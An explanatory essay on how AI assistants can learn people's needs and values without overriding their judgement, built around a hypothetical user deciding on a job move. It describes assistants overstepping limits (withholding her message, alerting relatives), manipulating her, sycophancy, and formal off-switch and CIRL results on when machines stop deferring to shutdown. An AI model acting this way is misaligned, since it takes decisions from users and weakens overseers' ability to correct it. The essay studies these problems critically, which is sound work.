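# How AI systems can learn human needs and values without overriding human judgement

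## Why understanding a person can lead to deciding for them

An AI assistant is a program that people can ask, in ordinary language, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Value alignment is the field that studies how to make such systems act in line with what people want, need and care about. Researchers agree on that broad goal but on little of the detail. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that some didn't define value alignment, while the definitions in the others were diverse and often shallow. The problem is now partly practical, because assistants can read people's mail, keep their calendars and store what they said last month. That access lets an assistant help more, but it also makes it easier for the assistant to decide things that were the person's to decide.

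Suppose a woman named Hanna is offered a better job in a city four hours away and has until Friday to answer. Her father is eighty-one, lives ten minutes from her and has fallen twice this year. On Tuesday night she asks her assistant, which has access to her messages and calendar, whether she should go. People ask assistants this kind of question fairly often. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, found that roughly 6% of sampled conversations sought guidance on what to do in the user's own life, and 26% of those concerned work and career.

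Here, a preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices or statements at one moment. Hanna has several, and they conflict. Her calendar shows that she cancelled two weekends away to sit with her father, which suggests she prefers to stay. But on Monday she told a friend she would leave tomorrow if she could. If she reflected after some sleep and a frank talk with her father, she might endorse an option that appears in neither her calendar nor that conversation, perhaps taking the job and coming back every second weekend.

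A person needs something if lacking it harms her, whether or not she asks for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports David Wiggins's distinction between instrumental needs, which depend on some further purpose (an arsonist needs a match), and categorical needs, which are by definition things a person must have to avoid harm. Hanna needs rest and company whichever city she lives in, and her father needs someone to notice when he falls. A list of needs does not tell a person how to weigh them, even though needs seem more objective than wants. The same entry gives James Griffin's example of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which they need, and a library extension, which they only want but care about more. Griffin thinks it odd to hold anyone obliged to give them the equipment instead.

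A value is a lasting standard a person uses to judge what is worth choosing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) contrasts values, which guide a person across many situations, with shallow preferences, which operate only in particular ones. Hanna values loyalty to her father and work that uses her abilities. Both values will probably outlast this week's moods, but they don't determine what she should write on Friday.

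### What an assistant could aim at

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers six possible targets for an AI system, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine. The simplest target is instructions, where the system does what the person tells it to do. But a system can take instructions too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and a program that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. If Hanna writes "clear my week so I can think", a literal assistant cancels her father's hospital appointment. Aiming at her expressed intentions would avoid that mistake, but grasping what people mean takes a great deal of background knowledge. People can also intend harm, or intend things out of ignorance or bad reasoning.

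A system could instead watch what Hanna does and infer what she wants, which is alignment with revealed preferences. The data are readily available, and economists have long studied the approach. Gabriel's technical objection is that any stretch of behaviour fits many reward functions (rules that give each outcome a number). Hanna might visit on Sundays out of love, duty, guilt or a wish for a free lunch. Behaviour also provides little information about situations a person rarely meets, and Hanna has never faced this choice. It is also unclear why revealed preferences should have authority. People choose what harms them through ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future, and they have preferences about how others should live. They also adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities reconcile themselves more easily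 to deprivation. For example, a woman who has looked after relatives since she was twenty may have stopped wanting a career because wanting one was painful.

Informed preferences, those she would have if she were rational and knew the facts, remove some of these errors. But no one can observe them, so someone has to work out what they are, and a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or others. Gabriel next considers interest or well-being, which includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. He thinks people disagree fairly little about the core of this list, and a system with this target would not assist in self-harm. It would still need a way to weigh Hanna's interests against her father's. Gabriel therefore leans towards values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. This is broader than Hanna's own standards.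 Principles can let a person decide within fixed limits, as John Stuart Mill's harm principle does. That leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them.

The assistant relies more on its own judgement about Hanna as its aim moves from following her instructions to promoting her well-being. She can quickly check whether it followed an instruction. But if it aims at her informed preferences or her well-being, it can contradict everything she has said and still count as serving her.

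### How present assistants learn

Developers train an assistant towards these targets rather than writing them in directly. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but not yet the habits of an assistant. Next, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use those comparisons to train a preference model, which estimates how much people would like a given answer, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Sharma and colleagues add that developers now often also train on artificial examples generated from documents of written principles, called constitutions or specifications. In one such step described by Anthropic, Claude writes two answers to an invented relationship problem, and a separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow the constitution.

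The human comparisons come closest to Gabriel's revealed preferences, but they cover only choices between texts, made soon after reading them. Hanna might know in two years whether the advice was good, but she is offered the thumbs-up button on Tuesday night. When Sharma and colleagues examined feedback from Claude users, they found above-average approval for conversations with a marked potential for what they call situational disempowerment, meaning distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions out of line with the person's values. They acknowledge that this could reflect a robust human wish to hand decisions over. But a rating records what the person wanted at that moment, not whether they would later stand by having handed the decision over.

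*Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve well-being, proposes training on longer-run outcomes instead. It concedes that such outcomes are hard to measure and responds to the worry about surveillance by proposing minimal, opt-in follow-ups. Some of the worry remains, because somebody has to keep asking Hanna or keep watching her to learn whether her move went well.

### When a decision is hers

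*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action in one's environment. A person can have this capacity and still act on wishes that a salesman planted in her, so agency alone is not enough here. A judgement is authentic if it expresses the person's own values and does not come from pressure or manipulation.

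Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a value one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the proposed conditions into competency (rational thought, self-control, freedom from systematic self-deception) and authenticity. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is authentically mine if I want it to be the one that moves me. Hanna's desire to leave is therefore her own if she also wants to be someone who acts on it. The standard objection is that reflection can be distorted in the same way as desire. If she grew up hearing that daughters stay, her approval of staying may have the same origin as her urge to stay, and testing that approval by a further approval starts a regress. John Christman and others therefore look at how she came to hold the desire. Christine Korsgaard writes of practical identities,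 the self-conceptions from which a person values things, such as being a daughter or an engineer. Here "identity" means roughly this, the commitments and history that make a decision hers.

Every account on this list has drawn objections, but an assistant can respect the distinction without a complete theory of it, as a decent friend does.

### Advice, and three ways of overriding

An assistant can override Hanna's judgement by acting against her decision. Suppose she tells it on Thursday to send her acceptance, but its model of her predicts that she will regret accepting, so it holds the message back or alerts her brother. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which examines AI models of a particular person's mind, warns that a proactive system may intervene at a moment the person would not have chosen, or notify others.

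It can also steer her decision by illegitimate means. Suppose the assistant's records show that any mention of the second fall upsets her, and the assistant mentions it each time she opens a flat listing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains that philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, though whether everything in between counts as manipulation remains an open question. This seems a clear enough case of manipulation, even though everything the assistant says may be true, because the repetition gives her no new reason and works only through her distress.

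The assistant can also make a decision that was Hanna's to make. She asks for help with a reply and receives a finished refusal, along with a tender message to her father about why she is staying. She sends both. Nobody contradicted or tricked her, but she may never have made the decision herself. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

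Even blunt advice is different, because it gives Hanna a reason that she can examine and reject, such as "You have applied for jobs in that city three times, so I think you would regret refusing." *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that many outside influences change a person's view and leave her autonomy intact, and contrasts them with technology that uses momentary desires to hold attention. Correcting facts is different too. If Hanna wrongly believes that her father will lose his care allowance when she moves, telling her so helps her act on her own goals. Sturgeon and colleagues count such corrections as support for agency, even when the corrections contradict the user.

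The boundary is harder to draw when she chooses to delegate. Letting the assistant pick the removal firm is usually uncontroversial, but she might also ask it to settle the whole question and promise to do as it says. Sharma and colleagues do not consider handing over authority disempowering in itself. For them, it depends on whether she comes to hold false beliefs, make inauthentic judgements or act out of line with her values. Sturgeon and colleagues are stricter. They test assistants with exactly this request, along with arguments for why the model should decide, and favour those that leave the decision to the user.

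### Why a better model weakens the reason to ask

An assistant that weighs expected losses will ask Hanna less often as it gets better at predicting her decisions. Let p be the probability that it correctly predicts what she would decide, L the loss if it acts on a wrong prediction, and c the loss from interrupting her. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, so the assistant should ask only when that exceeds c. Suppose L is 50 and c is 1. If p is 0.8, the expected loss is 10, and the assistant should ask. If p is 0.99, the expected loss is 0.5, and asking seems a waste of her time. Most people would want an assistant to handle dentist's appointments this way, but by the same reasoning it would also decide about the job without asking Hanna, once it could predict her choice accurately enough.

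*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a working system that infers users' motivations from their everyday interactions and goes directly from those insights to proposing actions. The paper raises the risk of paternalism and suggests that users could edit the proposals or supply the first idea.

The calculation omits any loss to Hanna from not having decided, even when the prediction was right. If we call this loss d, the assistant should ask whenever (1 − p) × L + d is greater than c. Because d does not shrink as the model improves, it matters a lot whether d is real, and for which decisions. Sturgeon and colleagues give two reasons for leaving important decisions to the user. The first is that current models should not make them based on a single brief exchange, but this reason weakens once an assistant has years of Hanna's messages. The second is that she should be the ultimate source of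 her actions, and better prediction does not weaken this reason.

The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a more specific argument in *Hard Choices*. Suppose Hanna judges that neither the new job nor staying is better. If the new job's salary then rises a little, she may reasonably still not find it better than staying. In that case the two options were never equal, because a small improvement to one of two equal options would make it better than the other. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. More information may not help Hanna choose, because the difficulty comes from how the options relate, not from what she doesn't know. But she can commit to one feature of an option, and so create a new reason to choose it.

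If this is right, there is no best answer for the model to find before she commits. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) applies the argument to AI. He grants that an algorithm could easily name an option, but argues that people who let it choose give up the power to shape who they are. Chang's own remedy, given in the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), is to teach models to recognise hard choices and present them to us, which she admits will be expensive.

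Some philosophers, including John Broome, reject Chang's view and explain hard choices by indeterminacy instead of parity. Even if a model could forecast which way Hanna will commit, the forecast would give her no reason to commit that way. The more serious limit, which Chang acknowledges, is that not every agonising choice is of the kind she describes. If Hanna is stuck only because she does not know how her father's health will develop, better information might settle the matter, and an assistant could help her by finding it.

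### When yielding fails her

People make mistakes, and an assistant that always defers to them can leave those mistakes uncorrected. Anthropic used an automatic grader to look for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. It appeared in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. If Hanna disputes an unwelcome but correct point about her father's condition, she needs the assistant to stand by it. The adaptive preferences Gabriel describes raise a deeper version of the same worry, because what Hanna says she wants may reflect twenty years of low expectations, which the assistant would reinforce by deferring to her.

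*Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good: the individual, her community, a company or a democratic institution. It leaves both questions open. *Position* proposes that users choose how much the assistant challenges them, see a short rationale tied to their own stated goals, and be able to override the assistant. It concedes that some paternalism remains even when users opt in.

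Those safeguards let the assistant disagree frankly with Hanna while leaving the choice to her. Cases where her competence is in doubt are harder. Suppose her messages show that she has been awake until four every night for three weeks. That is evidence of an unmet need, and perhaps of poorer judgement than usual. But ordinary people also lose sleep over big decisions. The assistant can tell her what it has noticed and suggest that she ask the employer for more time. If it held back her reply until she had slept, it would be deciding for her, even if she thanked it afterwards.

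## Learning goals from behaviour while staying open to correction

An assistant that weighs expected losses has less reason to ask Hanna as it gets better at predicting her. Since 2016, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have worked on a formal model meant to counter this. In the model, the machine's only goals are the person's. It starts out unsure what those goals are, and this uncertainty gives it a reason to let the person stop it. The mathematics is simple enough to follow by hand, and it also shows when this protection fails.

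The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse method starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method to align a machine with a person. First, a robot that watched someone make her morning coffee and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed aim of increasing her reward, whatever that turns out to be, easily solves this. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes she acts as though nobody were watching, but people who want to teach a robot to make coffee explain the steps, show it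 where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cups are bad.

### The assistance game

Their replacement is a game for two players, a human and a machine, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the world changes after both act. It also has a reward function R(s, h, m; θ), where s is the state, h is the human's action, m is the machine's action, and θ (theta) represents whatever determines what the human wants. Both players receive the same reward at every step, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Each player sees the state and the other's actions.

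The players differ only in that the human knows θ and the machine does not. The machine has a belief, here just a probability for each possible θ, which it updates as it watches her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine can play optimally using only the current state and this belief.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains from teaching the robot what she values. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Let θ be the value she places on a paperclip and 1 − θ the value she places on a staple, and suppose θ is 0.49. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot would conclude that she mainly values staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the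 robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was an efficient expert working alone would misread that choice, because it would infer that θ is exactly 0.5.

### One evening's evidence

To revise its belief, the machine needs an assumption about how people choose, usually that they choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is what the option is worth to her given her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes β (beta) as a rationality parameter. At β = 0, she chooses at random, so her behaviour carries no information about her goal. When β is large, she picks the best option almost every time.

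Suppose the assistant considers only two goals for Hanna, taking the job and staying near her father. Her cancelled weekends have left it at 30% for the job. On Wednesday she has a free hour and spends it looking at flats in the other city, though she could have read about home care. Let the flats be worth 1 more to her than the reading if she wants the job, and 1 less if she wants to stay. With β = 1 she looks at flats with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability for the job of

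(0.3 × 0.73) / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 0.54.

With β = 3, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the same hour raises the probability of the job hypothesis from 30% to 90%. With β = 0, it stays at 30%. How much the assistant learns therefore depends heavily on β, which describes how reliably Hanna acts on her goals, and the assistant can't work out β from the flat listings. She might also have been looking at flats to find out how she would feel, which fits neither hypothesis.

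In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot served her best when it assumed she was moderately rational. It learned nothing when it assumed she acted at random, and it also struggled when it assumed she acted perfectly, because many different goals would then have led her along the same path.

### Why uncertainty protects the off switch

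Many of the same researchers then asked when a machine of this kind would let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine is considering an action and has three options. It can go ahead without the person's approval, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. The action's value to her is U, which may be negative. She knows U, but the machine has only a belief about it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models U as a random draw by Nature before the game begins.

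Going ahead with the action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for her decision and she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of U and 0. Averaged over everything the machine considers possible, waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting improves on going ahead by the expected harm she prevents, and on switching off by the expected benefit she allows.

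Free information can never make a decision worse on average for the same reason. This reasoning holds only because her veto depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would mix the results of the other two options and could never beat the better one.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Hanna with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that she approves or vetoes wrongly with probability ε (epsilon). If the assistant acts alone, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it defers, good actions go through with probability 1 − ε and bad ones with probability ε, so the expected value is 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε, or 10p − 10ε. When p is above one half, deferring is better only if ε is below 1 − p.

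| p | Acting alone | Deferring, ε = 0.02 | Deferring, ε = 0.1 | Deferring, ε = 0.3 | Defers while |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.8 | 5 | 3 | ε < 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 | ε < 0.05 |

If Hanna is wrong one time in ten, the assistant asks her at p = 0.6 but not at p = 0.95. Her judgement is equally good in both cases, and only the assistant's confidence has changed. At 95% confidence, her veto is worth having only if the assistant thinks she is wrong less than one time in twenty, and very few people are that reliable about anything that matters.

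Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off with a more realistic kind of error, where Hanna slips mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is σ² × S − |μ| × C, where S measures how steeply her chance of approving rises with U and C is the probability that she overrides the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and her approval depends strongly on U, and more reason to act when it holds a strong opinion with little doubt. They give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. Most people would agree about the toddler, but the formula distinguishes Hanna from a toddler only by her mistakes and the assistant's confidence.

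A machine that is certain of U waits for the human's decision only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its off switch alone when the human has limited rationality.

A machine made to doubt more than the evidence warrants would keep asking people, but it would be less useful. An assistant built this way would consult Hanna about the dentist, for example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerated doubt reduces that value more when there are more actions to choose from.

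A better fix might be to restore the two quantities left out of the table, the loss d that Hanna suffers from not having decided and the burden c of interrupting her. The assistant should then defer while ε is below 1 − p + (d − c)/10. With d at 2 and c at 0, the threshold at p = 0.95 rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and even at p = 1 it is 0.2. An assistance game can account for both quantities because its reward can depend on who acted as well as on what happened, but designers would have to include such a reward among the goals that the machine considers possible.

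### When the list of goals is wrong

The machine computes p from its own model, so a bad model makes both its advice and its decisions about when to ask a person less reliable. Suppose the assistant puts p at 0.95 for a kind of action that turns out well only 60% of the time, and Hanna is wrong one time in ten. The assistant acts alone and gains 2 on average, when it would have gained 5 by asking her.

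*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The command protects people only if it gives the machine information about which actions are valuable, and it may not do so if the machine's set of possible goals is faulty. More observation does not always fix this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of a goal by how well that goal explains the evidence, so a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

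Suppose the designers' list of things Hanna might care about includes salary, career and distance from her father, but omits her wish to settle the matter with him in person before committing. She rejects three drafts of an acceptance letter. No goal on the list explains this well if she is choosing carefully, so the assistant raises its estimate of her error rate. It then has less reason to ask her, even though she was acting sensibly on a motive it could not represent.

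In simulations reported in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, and still produced more value than robots that obeyed blindly. The paper therefore recommends erring towards including more features. It also proposes a way to detect missing ones. A robot that estimates goals in a particular standard way should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if it is inclined to refuse, its model is probably missing a feature and it should become more obedient.

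*Should Robots be Obedient?* concludes that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, because a machine with a perfect model of human goals would always do better than one that obeys blindly. Carey instead prefers systems that follow shutdown commands even if their model of human goals is wrong, as long as weaker assumptions hold, for instance that one small, verified module works. A rule that the assistant never sends a job acceptance without Hanna's confirmation would work similarly. It would bind the assistant even when she is mistaken, and Carey reports difficulties with the simple ways of building such guarantees into a machine that learns values. But nobody has a perfect model of Hanna, and for a decision she makes once in ten years, a fixed rule seems worthwhile despite its occasional drawbacks.

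### When each knows something the other does not

The derivation also assumed that the human knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. Running old code on version 1.0 has a payoff of 3, and running new code on 2.0 has a payoff of 5. Old code on 2.0 fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, while new code on 1.0 crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5. All four combinations are equally likely.

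If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running unknown code brings −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it brings +2. The average over all four cases is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that the code is new whenever the assistant asks, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. So in half of all cases, an assistant that pursues only her goals acts without asking her, even though she makes no mistakes, because it has information she lacks.

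Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Limited messages can have the same effect, and Garber and colleagues construct games in which one additional message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

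Their results also contain a partial answer. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. It could show Hanna what it found in her father's hospital letters and let her decide. But this assumes she can absorb all of it without effort. With years of messages and records she can't, so somebody has to choose what she sees. Garber and colleagues find that when the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's asking, giving her more information can lower the joint payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to show her less. They also assume a single decision and free feedback, and note earlier work showing that the original off-switch results depend on feedback being free.

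### A game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when the machine had very little to learn about the human's goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the human already knows her goal, θ, to cut the computation by an exponential factor. It also removed the requirement that she be rational. But experiments still used fewer than twenty possible goals until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

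Their setting resembles the computer game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both gain a point for each block placed or broken correctly and lose a point for each one placed or broken wrongly. The assistant can help before it knows much, for example by digging out a foundation after the human has marked its outline, but it can't add decorations without knowing what the human wants.

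A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most guesses about blocks are wrong and lose points, so the assistant learned to build next to nothing, and its share of the house was 0%. Several adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, raised the share to 7% at best. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous because it may give the assistant an incentive to keep the human from building.

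The new method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting what the human wants and will do from choosing the assistant's actions. A neural network estimates which block the human wants at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at superhuman level, then uses those estimates to evaluate possible sequences of moves. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from about 200 to 158.

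To simulate humans, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models of them. A model that approximated the standard assumption about choice, exp(β × value), predicted real moves poorly and built houses much faster than people do. Models that imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly, and their small errors accumulated. A combination of imitation and planning did well on both measures, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. If the standard assumption is this inaccurate for people copying a visible blueprint, there is little reason to trust it as a description of Hanna in the week she has to decide.

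Each study participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to correction. When it had built the walls too high and a person broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

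That is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal from what someone does and accept correction on the way. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their method only with imitation training, because they judged that the full method used for chat assistants, which includes preference models, fits this game badly. The setting also suits the theory, because the goal is complete before the first move, the human can look it up, and a misplaced block loses only one point and can be removed. Success is measured partly by how much less the human has to do, which is reasonable for placing blocks but less clearly so when an assistant writes Hanna's refusal and her message to her father.

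The researchers sketch how language models could learn in the same way. Messages would count as actions. One model would play a person with a specified task, and another would judge at the end whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant would benefit from asking clarifying questions but not from fooling the simulated person, because the judge has the task description. This could suit programming, where the goal can be written as hidden tests. But nobody can write such a description for Hanna's decision before she has made it.

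### Two results from July 2026

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how well an assistant can do in general when it and a human must learn each other's behaviour over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds knowing only what she did, and both receive the same reward. The paper gives both players efficient procedures that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best pair of fixed rules, one for each player, chosen with hindsight. It also proves that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

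The method works because the human rarely changes how she signals, and the assistant adapts to each change. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4) after T rounds, or like 1/√T if the two agree on a code beforehand. After 10,000 rounds, these rates give 0.1 and 0.01 respectively.

The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. Preferences may vary from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play starts, so the guarantee doesn't cover preferences that the assistant changes. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, and the human must follow her half of the procedure. Hanna's decision about moving doesn't fit this setting, because she will face it only once and may have to wait two years to learn whether moving was right.

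Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which one move is enough to reveal the goal. Suppose two blocks are stacked, and the human adds a third before the robot adds a fourth. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially gives the side-only shape probability b. A side block is the human's only good move if she wants that shape, but one of two good moves if she wants the mixed shape. A robot that assumes she is simply building will therefore raise b to 2b/(1 + b) when she places a block at the side. If she wants the side-only shape and b starts at 0.2, her side block raises it to one third. The robot still considers the mixed shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. Putting her own block on top would also rule out the side-only shape. Whenever b starts below one third,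 she cannot get that shape, however rational the robot takes her to be.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes the human anticipates this. If she wanted the mixed shape, she would put her block on top, because that would make even the simple robot certain of her goal. A block at the side must therefore mean she wants the side-only shape, and the robot's probability for that shape rises to 1 in one step. The human can now redirect the robot whatever probabilities it started with.

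The full result holds only if every goal has its own signalling move, the human loses nothing by signalling, and she is almost perfectly rational and chooses her moves to teach. The paper checks the result by calculation, without human participants. It argues that such a robot is more responsive to people even when they are not teaching, but this seems doubtful in some cases. A person who wants the mixed shape and doesn't know that the robot expects a signal might well place the side block first, since either order suits her. The robot would then become certain of the wrong goal and spoil the shape. The simple robot would have finished it correctly if it had begun with b below one third.

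### Whether there is a fixed goal to learn

Every version of the game assumes that the human knows her own θ, but on Tuesday night Hanna doesn't know what she wants either. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects more generally that assistance games can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, meaning which numbers she would attach to outcomes, but not about whether she has one at all.

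The argument draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, loyalty and mercy can't be measured on a common scale. A utility function puts all outcomes on one scale, so if Berlin is right, it must suppress some real conflicts between values. Spizzirri also shares Gabriel's doubt that behaviour can establish what a person ought to choose. Finally, any fixed description of values goes out of date, because widely used AI systems change the situations to which words like "consent" and "helpful" apply. Spizzirri thinks attempts to solve one of these difficulties run into the others, and calls the combination a trap.

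One reply is to keep several objectives separate instead of measuring them on one scale. Spizzirri accepts that this describes values better but points out that the system must still act. It then needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision, and people cannot decide everything as the number of cases grows. This last objection is strong for a system that moderates millions of posts but much weaker for a personal assistant, whose owner faces a few decisions of this weight in a decade and can reasonably make them herself.

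Another reply is that the machine keeps learning, so its description of her can stay current. Spizzirri calls this the right direction but not enough, because the machine still works towards a fixed target between updates, and even continuous updates assume that it should aim at a formal target. Spizzirri proposes instead a system whose values form and change through its dealings with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. Spizzirri also grants that assistance games improve on their predecessors by accepting correction, and that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. Booking a removal firm and building a house from a blueprint are tasks of this kind.

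Berlin's view is contested, and people may well have goals stable enough for an assistant to estimate in most of what it does for them. The objection matters in choices like Hanna's. The off-switch derivation assumes that U is positive or negative before she answers, so that her veto reveals its sign. If the job and staying are on a par in Ruth Chang's sense, U has no sign until she commits herself, and p is not the probability of any fact that already holds. An assistant that has reached p = 0.95 then has no better grounds for acting without her than it had at 0.6.

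## Modelling needs and values instead of choices

If taking the job and staying are on a par for Hanna, an assistant can't learn which is worth more to her by watching her choose. It might do better to learn what she needs and values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for this kind of change in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the field's prevailing outlook "preferentist" and divide it into four claims. The first is that people act roughly as if to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents, including machines, maximise expected utility, the average worth of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy her preferences as far as it can, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They reject all four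 as general principles but keep preferences as evidence of what people care about.

### What a ranking leaves out

The usual model of choice, exp(β × value), treats mistakes as random. People also make systematic ones, such as fearing a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. A machine that tries to learn both a person's typical errors and her preferences can't separate the two from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person always picks what she likes least. Under that explanation, Hanna cancelled two weekends to sit with her father because she dislikes being with him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an approach called resource rationality. It allows for mistakes and gives a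 decision more weight as evidence when the person thought about it for longer.

Reward functions add up points for each moment, so they can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the system's record of each moment includes the promise. They also put every outcome on one scale, which Spizzirri objects to. Suppose Hanna scores three plans from 0 to 10, first for time with her father and then for work that uses her abilities. Moving and visiting only at Christmas gets 1 and 9, moving and visiting every second weekend gets 5 and 9, and staying gets 8 and 3. Any sensible model rules out the Christmas plan, because visiting every second weekend gives her more time with her father and scores the same for work.

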